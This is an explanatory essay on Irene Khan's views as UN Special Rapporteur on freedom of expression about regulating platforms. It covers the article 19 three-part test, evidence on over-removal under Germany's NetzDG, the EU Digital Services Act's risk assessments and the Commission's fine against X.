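# Irene Khan on platform regulation, content moderation and company transparency

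## Irene Khan's role and the human rights law she applied

Irene Khan, a human rights advocate from Bangladesh, was the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression from August 2020 until 2026. Much of her work in that role concerned platforms, the online services such as Facebook, YouTube and X that host and rank users' posts. Governments were writing laws for the platform companies, which were already engaged in content moderation, deciding every day which posts to remove, label or demote and which accounts to suspend. Khan held that the laws should govern how companies make and explain these decisions, not which lawful speech they carry. She based this position on a 1966 UN treaty and a set of UN standards for business from 2011.

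### The office and its limits

The UN Human Rights Council, a Geneva-based body of 47 states, appoints Special Rapporteurs as unpaid independent experts to report on one subject each. They are not UN staff. In November 2025 there were 46 thematic posts and 13 for single countries, according to UN News' *From ‘media deserts’ to the invisibility of women*. Governments, non-governmental organisations and national human rights institutions nominate the candidates, as the Center for Global Law and Justice (2026) explains in *Human Rights Council Concludes its 61st Regular Session*. A consultative group then makes a recommendation, and the Council's president makes the appointment with the members' approval. The post on freedom of expression dates from 1993.

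Khan worked mainly through thematic reports, which she presented to the Council and to the UN General Assembly. She could also write to governments and companies about a particular law or case, make public statements, and pay official visits to countries that invited her, as she did to Germany in January 2026. In 2021 she wrote to Malaysia, and she cited that letter in *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* (Khan, 2021) when she criticised "false news" laws that give officials unfettered discretion with no judge to check them.

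Khan's reports and letters are not legally binding. A Special Rapporteur cannot strike down a statute, fine a company or order it to restore a deleted post, and a government can ignore her letter without legal consequence. Her reports matter to the extent that courts, legislators and campaigners find the reasoning good enough to use. Diplomats sometimes use it too. A draft resolution before the UN Human Rights Council (2026), dated 30 June, refers to Khan's reports of 2022 and 2023. But governments give up little by agreeing in the Council. At a June 2026 press conference held by OHCHR, the UN human rights office, Khan said that almost all the governments had supported her in the Council the day before. She asked them, "what are you going to do about it now?"

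Khan was the first woman in the post, according to Impact Iran's *Irene Khan* (2023). She had been Secretary-General of Amnesty International from 2001 to 2009 and later ran the International Development Law Organization, an intergovernmental body that promotes the rule of law. In July 2026 the Council appointed Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez of Mexico to succeed her (Universal Rights Group, 2026, *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council*). He had directed the Mexico and Central America office of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation. By November he was consulting on his priorities for the next three years. In reply, the Global Network Initiative asked him to closely examine governments' growing powers over data and communications and how openly they make digital policy (Anjum, 2026, *GNI Submission on the Strategic Priorities of the UN Special Rapporteur*).

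### What states may restrict, and what they must prohibit

The treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 170 states had ratified by 2018. Its article 19 protects opinion and expression separately and to different degrees.

The right to hold opinions is absolute. A state may not punish people for what they think, force them to disclose it, or coerce them into holding or dropping a view, even in an emergency or in the public interest. Khan noted in 2021 that lawyers had paid little attention to this right until recently. She argued that manipulating a person's thinking without consent also violates it, and her digital examples were microtargeting and content curation, meaning the selection and ranking of posts by a platform's recommender system.

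Where that line falls matters a good deal because the right is absolute, so no benefit to the public can justify a recommender system that crosses it. Khan accepted that people influence one another constantly and that openness to influence is part of autonomy. She was concerned with whether the person knew about the influence and consented to it. In a footnote she quoted the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad for a somewhat more demanding threshold, under which non-consensual influence must overwhelm a person's mental autonomy or manipulate their reasoning. Ordinary ranking, which most users know about at least vaguely, may well not meet that threshold.

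Expression has broad protection with room for exceptions. Article 19 covers information and ideas of every kind, in any medium and across borders, including those that shock or offend. A state that wants to limit it must satisfy all three parts of a test in article 19(3):

1. Legality. A law must set the limit, and the public must be able to read it and tell what it forbids. Secret rules fail, and so do vague ones that leave officials to decide as they please.
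2. Legitimate aim. The limit must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. The list is closed.
3. Necessity and proportionality. The limit must actually help to protect that interest, and it must be the least restrictive means of doing so.

David Kaye, the American legal scholar who held the post before Khan, stressed in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Kaye, 2018) that the state bears the burden of proving a restriction on speech is necessary, both when it passes a restrictive law and when it applies the law to a particular statement. Khan said that judging necessity involves looking at how directly the speech causes the harm, how severe the harm is and how soon it would come. She considers criminal penalties disproportionate in all but the most egregious cases.

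Article 19(3) does not list truth among the aims that can justify restricting expression. Khan therefore concluded that prohibiting false information is not in itself a legitimate aim, and that people have a right to express ill-founded opinions. A state that wants to ban a falsehood has to name the listed interest that the falsehood damages and show a close, concrete link between the two. This holds even for disinformation, which Khan defined in 2021 as false information that someone spreads intentionally to cause serious social harm. She used "misinformation" for falsehoods that people pass on unknowingly. "Serious social harm" is a looser phrase than anything in article 19(3), so a post can meet her definition of disinformation even when a state may not ban it.

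Many statutes fail the first part of the test. Khan quoted a provision from Singapore under which "a statement is false if it is false or misleading", a definition that does not help speakers know what they may publish.

Article 20(2) of the Covenant requires states, rather than merely permitting them, to prohibit incitement by law. Incitement here means speech that promotes hatred of people for their nationality, race or religion and so incites others to discriminate against them, treat them with hostility or attack them. The article does not mention whether the speech is true. It also does not require criminal punishment, since a civil or administrative ban is also a prohibition by law. Kaye added that a ban under article 20(2) must still pass the three-part test, so a government cannot avoid the test by calling speech hateful.

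Khan used the Rabat Plan of Action to decide when incitement is grave enough for the criminal law. Experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted this guidance in Morocco in 2012. It has six factors: the context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. The same sentence about a minority may therefore warrant prosecution if a militia leader says it during ethnic fighting, but probably not if an anonymous account with a dozen followers posts it in a calm country.

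States can thus err by tolerating incitement or by suppressing speech that the Covenant protects. Khan warned against both in June 2026, when she read out from her last report that states "must never seek to legitimise prohibited speech" and must not prohibit legitimate expression.

### Two false posts before an election

An invented example shows how the test works. A country is holding a national vote on a Tuesday. Two days before, an anonymous account announces that polling in one city has moved to Wednesday, which the author knows is untrue. The same evening, a minister posts that the government has created a million jobs, when the official figure is 300,000.

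A law against posting a false voting date can satisfy legality by describing the offence precisely, for instance as knowingly publishing a false date, place or method of voting during the campaign. Its aim is legitimate because taking part in public affairs is one of the "rights of others" that Kaye named as a legitimate ground. The case for necessity also looks strong. A voter who believes the post stays at home on Tuesday, the harm doesn't depend on anyone else's decision, and the lost vote can't be restored. Had the post appeared three weeks earlier, a correction from the electoral commission might have been enough, and removal would then have been harder to defend as the least restrictive means. Khan allowed for this kind of law, writing that electoral laws may forbid falsehoods about electoral integrity, provided that the ban is narrow, limited in time and drafted so that it does not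 restrict political debate.

The minister's boast is just as false and may change more votes, but banning it would still fail the test at nearly every point. A ban on "false claims about government performance" would let officials decide what counts as performance and which statistics settle the matter. None of the listed interests is obviously at stake. Any harm would depend on the judgement of voters, who can hear rivals and journalists dispute the number. International law also gives especially strong protection to speech on matters of public interest, including speech by politicians. The authority enforcing the ban might well answer to the minister.

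A harder case is a candidate who claims, without evidence, that postal ballots are fraudulent. The claim bears on electoral integrity, and Khan's 2021 report includes Donald Trump's attacks on postal voting in 2020 among its examples of harmful disinformation. Yet how a country should run its elections is also a proper subject of political argument, and loss of confidence is a slower and less certain harm than a missed polling day. Two careful judges could ask the questions the test requires and still reach different answers.

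### What companies owe, and what Khan added to Kaye's work

The Covenant binds states, so a platform that deletes a lawful post has not breached it. The treaty applies to companies only indirectly, through the state's obligation to make sure that businesses do not interfere with people's expression. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, are the standard that applies to companies directly, but they are not binding.

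Under the Guiding Principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by business, through laws, regulators and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate. They should avoid causing or contributing to harm and carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing effort to identify, prevent and mitigate the harm their products and operations may do. When harm occurs, states and companies are both responsible for providing a remedy. A user whose account a platform has wrongly suspended, for example, should be able to use a working complaints procedure at the company and also turn to a court or other public body. Where local law conflicts with human rights, the company should respect those rights as far as it can.

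Kaye's 2018 report applied this scheme to content moderation. He had visited Facebook, Google, Twitter and other companies, and he described them as "enigmatic regulators" running a kind of "platform law" with little clarity, consistency or remedy. He found that few companies applied human rights principles, and that most of those that did considered them only when a government made threats or demands. Kaye asked companies to adopt human rights law as their standard at every stage, from writing the rules to enforcing them. One practical reason was that a company refusing an authoritarian government's demand is in a stronger position if it cites article 19, a norm the government may have ratified, than if it cites its own terms of service.

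Kaye was also wary of the demands states were making of companies. Germany's 2017 network enforcement law threatened large platforms with heavy penalties if they did not remove illegal content within very short deadlines. He argued that such pressure leads companies to take down lawful posts as a precaution, and that public institutions should generally decide complex questions of fact and law.

The three-part test was written for governments, so it needs adjustment before it can apply to companies. A platform can publish clear rules and try labelling content before resorting to deletion, but it does not pass laws or have national security of its own to protect.

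Khan adopted this framework, calling her predecessor's work "ground-breaking". In 2021 she added a demand that platforms review their business models. Kaye had mostly asked how a company should treat a given post, while Khan also asked why the post had spread so far. She argued that platforms earn money by holding attention, so their algorithms favour sensational material, which helps false stories spread. If she was right, a company could moderate every post by flawless rules and still contribute to the spread of false stories.

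This diagnosis was plausible, but Khan had less evidence for it than her tone suggested. The passage on amplification cites no measurement of the effect. Elsewhere in the report she acknowledged that researchers lacked the data to settle how large the problem was, that disinformation made up a small part of the information in circulation, and that only a small proportion of people seemed to encounter it. These concessions somewhat weaken the case against the business model. They weaken the case for sweeping bans on false speech much more, because a state has to prove that a ban is necessary. Her sources were also lopsided. Submissions came from 119 civil society and academic bodies but only three governments and three companies, although she consulted more widely in meetings.

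### Khan's reports on platforms

Six of her reports bear directly on platforms:

- April 2021, to the Human Rights Council: *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* (A/HRC/47/25), on the threat from disinformation and the responses of states and companies.
- August 2022, to the General Assembly: Khan's *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression during armed conflicts* (2022) (A/77/288), on the manipulation of information in wartime and the part that social media companies play in it.
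- 2023, to the General Assembly: a report on gendered disinformation (A/78/288), the use of falsehoods to drive women and others out of public life because of their gender.
- June 2025, to the Human Rights Council: Khan's *Freedom of expression and elections in the digital age* (2025) (A/HRC/59/50), on speech, platforms and voting.
- October 2025, to the General Assembly: a report on threats to freedom of expression online. Khan spoke on the governance of social media before the Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, on 22 October.
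- June 2026, to the Human Rights Council: *Freedom of expression in new frontiers* (A/HRC/62/67), her last report, on how state power, large technology companies and geopolitical interests interact, as CADE (2026) summarised it in *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*.

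## Why Khan wanted laws to govern company processes and not lawful speech

Khan made her case in the April 2021 report on disinformation, when many governments were drafting platform laws and often borrowing from one another. She distinguished content-based regulation, which specifies speech that platforms must remove or carry, from process-based regulation, which specifies how platforms must make, explain, disclose and review their decisions, without naming viewpoints to remove.

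Roughly, a law is content-based if an inspector has to judge what posts say to enforce it, and process-based if not. A statute ordering platforms to delete false claims about vaccines within a day is content-based, because the inspector has to read posts and decide whether they are false. If a statute instead orders platforms to tell users why a post came down and to hear appeals, the inspector only has to check that the company sent reasons and answered appeals, whatever the posts said.

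### The argument of the 2021 report

Khan did not set out her reasoning as a formal argument, but it rests on four claims that appear in different parts of the report:

1. A state may not make a company remove speech that the state could not lawfully ban itself.
2. Courts, not companies, should decide whether speech is illegal.
3. Fines and short deadlines lead companies to remove lawful speech as a precaution.
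4. Much of the harm comes from amplification, advertising incentives and secrecy, which removal orders do not reach.

Khan concluded that states should regulate social media mainly by requiring companies to be transparent, give users due process and carry out human rights due diligence. She also concluded that the law should define, guarantee and limit the regulator's independence and remit.

Khan's position that states should not force companies to remove lawful speech follows almost directly from the three-part test, since a government that cannot ban a post should not get the same result by threatening the company that hosts it. She judged lawfulness by international law, so if a parliament makes it a crime to insult the president, an order to delete the insult still violates the Covenant. This is the firmest part of her argument, but it does not cover laws that require companies to remove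 only speech the state is entitled to ban, such as incitement. Her objection to those laws depends on her claims about courts and over-removal.

Khan complained that states were handing platforms "speech police" functions that belong to judges. An earlier Special Rapporteur's report, in a passage reproduced by the Carter Center, had asked states not to make government agencies or companies the arbiters of lawful expression. ARTICLE 19's *Watching the watchmen* (2021) states more bluntly that only courts can determine whether speech is illegal.

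Taken literally, Khan's claim that a court should rule before a company removes content is unworkable. Facebook and YouTube received about 318,000 complaints under a single German law in the first half of 2023, or some 1,750 a day, according to The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024). The legal scholar Rachel Griffin argues in *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech* that state institutions could not plausibly make the first decision on that scale, and that such close state supervision of what people write would itself endanger free speech. Khan objected to removals "without a judicial or even a quasi-judicial order", so a tribunal might have satisfied her. The workable version of her claim would let companies make the first decision, as long as a court can make the final one.

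Even that version depends on honest courts. Khan's report describes a Myanmar military unit, the "Tatmadaw true news information team", that posted doctored and mislabelled photographs about the Rohingya crisis. Facebook blocked the unit's accounts in August 2018, and it is hard to imagine a Myanmar court ordering it to do so.

The claim about amplification is that a removal order deals with one post after publication but leaves the recommender system that spread it unchanged. Griffin cites some of the measurements that Khan's report lacked. A leaked internal Facebook study from 2016 found that more than a third of Germany's large political groups on the site promoted hate speech, and that 64% of the people who joined did so because of Facebook's own recommendations.

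Khan wrote that outsiders lacked the information to understand how algorithms promote certain content, and that it was unclear whether any platform had reviewed its business model as part of its due diligence. Disclosure rules would have revealed both, but disclosure does not change how a company earns its money. Khan also asked states to use data protection law to limit the tracking and targeting on which platforms' advertising depends, so her proposals went somewhat beyond process rules for moderation.

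The regulator needs independence and limited powers because an official who supervises procedures can also use them to censor. Suppose an agency has to approve a platform's plan for handling election rumours. If a minister can dismiss the agency's head, the agency may keep rejecting the plan until the platform keeps criticism of the minister out of users' feeds. An independent agency with an open-ended power to reduce "harm" could do much the same on its own initiative.

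### Do fines make companies delete too much?

Khan's example of over-removal was Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which Kaye had criticised. The law applied in full from January 2018 and covered commercial platforms with more than two million users in Germany. When a user complained, the platform had to remove "manifestly illegal" posts within 24 hours and other illegal posts generally within a week. Griffin gives the maximum fine as €5 million, while Leuzinger, writing for The Future of Free Speech, gives €50 million, the ceiling for companies. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has replaced most of the German law.

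Like Kaye, Khan expected platforms under such laws to "err on the side of caution". A company risked a fine if it left illegal posts up, but usually lost nothing by deleting lawful ones. Whether companies acted on this incentive has to be checked against evidence.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that advocates for free expression, made the most detailed count. Its researchers followed 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels of media outlets and politicians, 20 in each of France, Germany and Sweden, for two weeks per country in June and July 2023. Software collected comments every eight to ten minutes and recorded which ones later disappeared. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 (3.4%) did. Legal experts then read 1,000 of the missing comments from each platform in France and in Germany, and all 1,624 from Sweden, to decide whether they broke national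 law.

| Country and platform | Comments that disappeared | Lawful share of the vanished comments examined |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |

More than half the comments that disappeared in every sample were ordinary expressions of opinion, and in both German samples the share was above 80%. The think tank suggested that fear of NetzDG fines might explain the German results, but acknowledged that it could not establish this from its data.

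There are good reasons to doubt the link. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the author had deleted a comment. "Lawful" comments also included spam, which made up 29.5% of the Swedish Facebook sample and whose removal few people would consider a loss to free expression. NetzDG applied to both platforms, yet the German Facebook pages lost comments at half the French rate. An earlier Danish study, which the think tank cites, is even stronger evidence against the link. On five Danish media pages on Facebook, 6.2% of comments disappeared and only 1.1% of those were illegal, although Denmark had no equivalent of NetzDG. Platforms and page owners seem to delete mostly lawful comments with or without the threat of a fine, because their own rules are stricter than the law.

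Complaint figures are evidence against mass over-removal. A Counter Extremism Project study of the law's early results reported removal rates ranging from 21.2% of complaints at Facebook down to 10.8% at Twitter, and found no habit of removing posts without first assessing them. In the first half of 2023, Facebook removed or blocked content after 13.1% of complaints and YouTube after about 16%. A company that deleted whatever users reported would have a rate close to 100%. There is also evidence of under-removal. When the Counter Extremism Project reported illegal posts to YouTube, Facebook and Instagram as a test in February 2020, the platforms, especially YouTube, often left up manifestly illegal material.

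But the complaint figures are incomplete. Most platforms checked a reported post against their own community standards first and considered German law only if the post didn't break those standards, so a deletion prompted by the law could be recorded as routine enforcement of the platform's own rules. Facebook's first report listed 886 NetzDG complaints, compared with more than 200,000 each at Twitter and YouTube, and the authorities later fined the company for misleading users into using a different complaint channel. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (2019), an analysis of the first company reports, concluded that they contained too little information to guide further legislation.

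Critics of NetzDG usually claim more than the evidence supports. Griffin thinks it plausible that the law pushed doubtful cases towards deletion, perhaps more for some communities than others, but nobody has shown that it caused over-removal on a large scale. To show that, researchers would need data from before and after the law, including who deleted each post and why. Khan called over-removal a risk, which was fair. The uncertainty weakens the government's case more than hers, since under the Covenant the state has to prove that a restriction is necessary.

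### How the distinction sorts real laws

NetzDG is hard to classify. It created no new speech offences but referred to about 20 provisions of the criminal code, and much of it concerned procedure, such as accessible complaint forms, reasons for each decision and half-yearly public reports. Griffin explains that the authorities could fine a platform for a systematically inadequate complaints system but not for deciding a single complaint wrongly or late. She adds that routinely deleting posts without checking their legality would arguably breach the law as much as routinely leaving illegal posts up.

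Khan nevertheless had grounds for objecting. NetzDG's procedure existed to get particular speech removed, and it made companies apply criminal law under deadlines. The offences included defamation and religious insult, and she wanted states to repeal criminal libel altogether. The Federal Office of Justice, which oversaw the procedure, was part of the justice ministry and so lacked the independence she required. She also worried about imitation. NetzDG did not penalise disinformation, but other governments cited it when they proposed laws that did. By Griffin's account, 25 countries had passed similar legislation by 2021.

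Khan criticised laws in Kenya, Pakistan and Russia that let the authorities compel platforms to remove whatever officials considered illegal, including supposed "fake news", with little or no due process or without a prior court order. Platforms that refused faced heavy fines or blocking. These laws clearly conflict with nearly every part of her argument, and would do so even if companies never removed more posts than the laws required.

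In early 2021 some governments instead tried to limit what platforms could remove. After Twitter, Facebook and other platforms suspended Donald Trump following the attack on the US Capitol, Poland proposed to make companies restore posts that a largely government-controlled body considered lawful. A Brazilian proposal would have penalised platforms whose terms of service allowed them to remove posts because of their viewpoint. Lawyers call such duties "must-carry" rules. Khan distrusted these rules, which protect speech from companies but still let the state decide what a platform shows.

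In the 2024 study, 18.7% of the comments that disappeared from the Swedish YouTube channels were hate speech that Swedish law allows. A strict must-carry law, which would require platforms to restore every lawful post, would bring those comments back, along with the spam. Khan warned that such duties "could be detrimental" if they ignored the international prohibition of hate speech. She proposed instead giving users a way to challenge removals, which would hold companies to their published rules without letting the government decide which posts stay up.

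Khan was more open to proposals in Brazil, France and the United States to limit the amplification of illegal "or otherwise harmful" content. She wrote that they could help if legislators drafted them precisely and sought "only to suppress undue reach". This fits badly with the rest of her position, because "otherwise harmful" content is lawful, and a law that singles it out for demotion regulates speech, though more mildly than a removal order. She did not say when reach becomes undue. ARTICLE 19 was stricter, holding that regulation should deal with illegal speech and leave "legal but harmful" speech alone.

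Her concession is easier to defend if it covers only limits that apply to every post. WhatsApp, for example, restricted how many people a user could forward a message to, particularly around elections. A law could require such a cap without anyone judging the content of the messages.

### Two objections

Rules on process also affect which speech stays online. A complaints procedure favours people who complain, and Griffin notes that some users have turned reporting tools against groups that suffer discrimination. Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights*, argues that NetzDG and the Digital Services Act both put lawful expression at risk by delegating moderation to private companies, although Khan's supporters would call only the Digital Services Act process-based.

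The best reply is that rules about company processes do affect which speech stays up, but they are still different from rules about speech itself. Rules of evidence similarly affect who goes to prison, but a parliament that writes them is not choosing whom to convict. Legislators can also correct a procedure that favours removal by giving the person who posted the same rights as the person who complained. Germany did roughly this in June 2021, when it amended NetzDG so that both could challenge a decision. The reply holds only if the regulator judges the procedure and leaves the results alone, so it fails where the government controls the regulator.

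Khan's position includes some rules on content, so "process, not content" is too simple a summary. She told states not to compel the removal of content that is "legitimate under international human rights law". They may still legislate against speech outside this protection, and they must ban incitement. She also accepted narrow election laws against falsehoods about the voting process. On this reading, the Covenant limits what content rules may cover, judges apply those rules, and process rules govern how platforms handle everything else.

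The position is consistent, but courts can act too slowly. A call to attack a minority can circulate for days before a judge rules on it, so the company has to act first. Khan wanted companies to base their rules on human rights standards and to involve people as well as filters in removal decisions, particularly where violence was a risk. This is sensible advice, though it gives companies much of the work that she elsewhere reserved for courts.

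### "Smart regulation" in 2026

Khan called for "not excessive regulation, but smart regulation based on international human rights law", with regulators free of political influence, at the press conference on her last report on 18 June 2026 (OHCHR transcript). Her OECD essay *To tackle disinformation, we must uphold freedom of opinion and expression* (Khan, 2021) had already urged states to use "smart" regulation to enforce transparency, accountability and due diligence instead of compelling companies to remove legitimate content.

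Khan held the same position in her final report. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*, she accepted the need for platform oversight but warned that regulation can be used to suppress lawful expression when it lacks independence, transparency or a basis in human rights standards.

Khan's position changed most on market power. In 2021 she mentioned growing concern about the dominance of the largest companies and mainly asked the companies to respond to it. In 2026 she told governments that breaking the monopoly "must be a priority", because a platform with three billion monthly users is almost impossible to regulate. If she is right, the 2021 recommendation was incomplete, since an independent regulator with a well-drafted remit may still be too weak to make such a company obey.

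Media Rights Agenda lists interoperability and data portability among Khan's remedies. Interoperability lets users of different services communicate with each other, and data portability lets people take their data with them when they leave. ARTICLE 19 had already recommended interoperability in 2021, along with separating the hosting of posts from their curation. None of these measures requires an official to judge what a post says, so Khan could add competition policy to her 2021 position without giving up its limits on content rules.

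## How Khan judged the EU Digital Services Act and UNESCO's platform guidelines

The European Union was drafting the Digital Services Act when Khan published her 2021 report, so she could comment on a actual proposal for roughly the kind of law she wanted. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed it in December 2020, and the EU adopted it in 2022. In 2023 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines on platforms for governments everywhere. Both texts contain much that Khan had asked for. Their problems concern the two conditions she attached in 2021, narrow drafting and independent regulators.

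### What the Act requires

When a platform removes or demotes a post in the EU, or suspends an account, it must tell the user why. The user can then complain to the company free of charge, take the dispute to a certified outside body whose decisions are not binding, or sue. Khan had pointed out in 2021 that platforms did not appear to offer any appeal against demotion, a gap these rules filled.

Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

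- They must keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they run, showing what each one said, who paid for it and which groups it targeted.
- They must give qualified researchers access to data.
- They must assess systemic risks every year, meaning society-wide harms linked to the design or use of the service, and take steps to reduce them.
- They must pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year.

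The Commission supervises these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Human Rights Watch (2022) called the Act "a promising step forward", partly because companies would have to disclose how many moderators they employ for each official EU language. A Bulgarian newspaper could then check whether a platform has enough moderators who read Bulgarian.

An inspector can enforce most of these duties without judging the content of any post. The yearly risk assessment is the exception, and it has caused most of the argument about whether the Act regulates speech.

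### Khan's verdict before and after the Act became law

In 2021 Khan wrote that rules on transparency and due process "can make a positive contribution" to human rights and the public accountability of platforms. She reserved judgement on the risk assessments, saying that whether they would protect rights and reduce disinformation would depend on how clearly and narrowly the final law defined them, and on whether regulators were effective and independent.

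By June 2025 Khan was warmer towards the Act. In her report on elections, she called it "a promising example of smart regulation, despite some limitations", and wrote that it focused on due diligence rather than content. She did not specify the limitations. Her footnote cites a submission from CELE, a research centre on free expression at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, whose researchers are among the Act's more severe critics.

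Khan's best example of the Act working was Romania. In December 2024 the country's constitutional court annulled a presidential election over concerns about foreign manipulation through TikTok, and the Commission opened proceedings against the company. Before the rerun in May 2025, while the investigation was still open, TikTok hired Romanian-language experts and specialists in covert influence and improved how it detected and labelled political accounts. Khan took this as a sign that strong oversight can spur platforms to act. She may be right, though an annulled election would have embarrassed TikTok into doing something even without the Act. None of the measures she listed required TikTok to remove political opinions.

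Khan also noted that the Act's mechanism for giving independent researchers data from large platforms was not yet working. The Commission adopted the missing rules the following month.

In 2026 she was less specific. Her final report, as Media Rights Agenda summarised it, contrasted regulation that makes platforms more accountable with measures that amount to censorship or excessive state control. At the June press conference, however, she criticised a ban on social media for children under 16, which was under discussion in the EU. She said that such bans do not work and deprive children of information, and that governments should instead compel companies to make their services safe for children (OHCHR transcript). She had praised the Act because she likewise preferred duties on companies to limits on users' speech.

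### Do risk assessments bring content control back?

The draft that Khan read in 2021 covered risks to public debate and elections only if they came from "intentional manipulation" of a service, for example through networks of fake accounts. The final Act dropped that limit and requires companies to assess any actual or foreseeable negative effect on "civic discourse", elections and public security. By Khan's own standard of clear and narrow drafting, this part of the final Act is worse than the draft, but she did not mention the change when she praised the Act in 2025.

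Suppose videos claiming postal ballots are fraudulent spread widely before a vote. Such claims are generally lawful, and the Act doesn't let the Commission order the platform to delete a lawful video. But the platform has to consider how the videos may affect the election and decide how to respond. It could shut down fake accounts that promote them, slow the resharing of all videos for a week, or demote every video that questions postal voting. Only the third option depends on what people say, and it may also be the cheapest and the easiest to show to an auditor as a step taken against the risk.

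In *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance* (2025), CELE researchers del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte accept that the Act could make European platforms more competitive and more respectful of rights. But they argue that in its present form it is "prone to be misused as a powerful tool for censorship", and that its risk-based approach could displace human rights as the basis of the rule of law.

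The second point is more fundamental. Article 19 of the Covenant requires a state to justify each restriction by naming the law, the aim and the need. A risk assessment is used to judge whether some overall harm has gone down across millions of posts. A person whose video the platform demoted has no law to challenge, because the platform did not act under a law that forbade the video. She will get a statement of reasons that cites the company's terms of service, and her appeal will probably depend on whether the company applied those terms correctly. If the company tightened the terms because it feared the Commission, her case file will not show this.

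The EU's own description of the Act partly supports this objection. Khan had written in a report that the Act does not focus on content. Responding to that report in June 2025, the *EU Statement* said the Act requires platforms to mitigate "systemic risks such as disinformation and hate speech". Much disinformation is lawful, as Khan had insisted since 2021. In February 2025 the Commission had also endorsed bringing a previously voluntary code of practice on disinformation under the Act from July.

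Defenders can point to safeguards in the text. Harm to freedom of expression is itself one of the risks that companies must assess, so a platform that deletes too much has a systemic risk to report. The steps it takes must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and it must consider their effect on fundamental rights. *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?* (2025), from the Oversight Board that Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, takes its title from that standard. It advises the whole industry on respecting free expression when companies assess and reduce risks. The Board treated the danger to expression as something that better assessments could reduce, while the CELE researchers think the approach itself is at fault. Its advice suggests that, two years after the first assessments were due, companies were still not weighing expression properly.

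These safeguards depend on the body that applies them, so the dispute is mainly about Khan's second condition. The Act requires national regulators to act with complete independence. But the Commission, which supervises the risk duties of the largest platforms, is a political body. National governments nominate its members, and it negotiates trade agreements. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, published a letter warning Elon Musk, the owner of X, about his duties under the Act hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on the platform. The Commission said afterwards that it had not agreed the timing or wording of the letter. No fine followed, but a company might understandably read such a message as a warning about a particular political conversation.

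The figures from Germany suggest restrained enforcement rather than censorship. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal network agency that houses the country's coordinator for the Act, reported on 2025, its first full calendar year of enforcement. The report recorded 2,033 formal complaints, of which 26 led to proceedings and none to a fine (PPC Land, 2026). The agency's head said enforcement was still at "an early phase". Khan, however, wanted regulators to be effective as well as independent.

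National complaint figures also cannot show what happens between the Commission and the largest companies. If officials press a platform to demote lawful posts, they are more likely to do it in a meeting or an email than in a formal decision. In 2021 Khan told companies to be open about governments' requests and not to make deals "behind closed doors". Publishing what the Commission and the platforms say to each other about lawful content would answer the critics better than repeating that the Act protects expression.

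### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Act. According to Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026), about €45 million was for X's paid blue checkmark, which the Commission said misled users because X did not adequately check who was behind the accounts. About €35 million was for an advertising archive that lacked required details about the ads' content and targeting. The remaining €40 million was for restricting researchers' access to public data.

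Khan had asked for both the archive and the data. In 2021 she complained that platforms' advertising archives often contained too little information, and she wanted the archives to show targeting, actual reach and the amount spent. In 2025 she criticised X for making its data prohibitively expensive for researchers, citing an article by two researchers on why they were suing the company for data about the German election.

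The Commission's case against X shows how officials can enforce a process rule without judging anyone's opinions. An official can test the archive by looking up an advertisement and checking whether the required details are there, and can test data access by reading X's terms and reviewing how it handled researchers' applications. Neither result depends on the views posted on X. X can dispute what the law requires or whether the fine is proportionate, but it would struggle to show that the Commission punished a viewpoint by requiring a complete list of advertisements.

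The case has limits as evidence. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and took two years to decide these three points. It postponed the questions of how X dealt with illegal content and manipulated information, which are much more likely to require officials to judge what posts say. The choice of whom to investigate can also be biased even when the rule is neutral, so a sound finding against X does not show that the Commission would have pursued a friendlier company just as hard.

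X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would deal with the checkmark, and 90 to fix the faults in the archive and in data access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X challenged the decision at the EU's General Court in February 2026. The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine* lists Musk among the applicants, along with several companies linked to X. This was the first court challenge to a fine under the Act. Court review matters more here than it would for an independent regulator, because the Commission lacks the kind of independence Khan wanted.

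### American pressure and Khan's reply

Opponents in the United States describe the Act as censorship. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II*, an interim staff report of the House Judiciary Committee dated 3 February 2026, is part of an investigation into how far foreign laws and officials lead companies to censor speech in the United States. The committee had already accused the Commission of weaponising the Act in July 2025. It ordered ten technology companies to hand over their communications with foreign governments about content moderation. Those communications are the right place to look for informal pressure, though the committee seems to have reached its conclusion early.

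Some of the Act's critics are in Europe too. ADF International, a Christian legal advocacy organisation, reports in *EU ignores free speech concerns in review of censorial Digital Services Act* (2025) that it coordinated a letter from more than 100 people warning that the Act could lead to censorship worldwide. The Commission replied that the Act did not threaten free speech.

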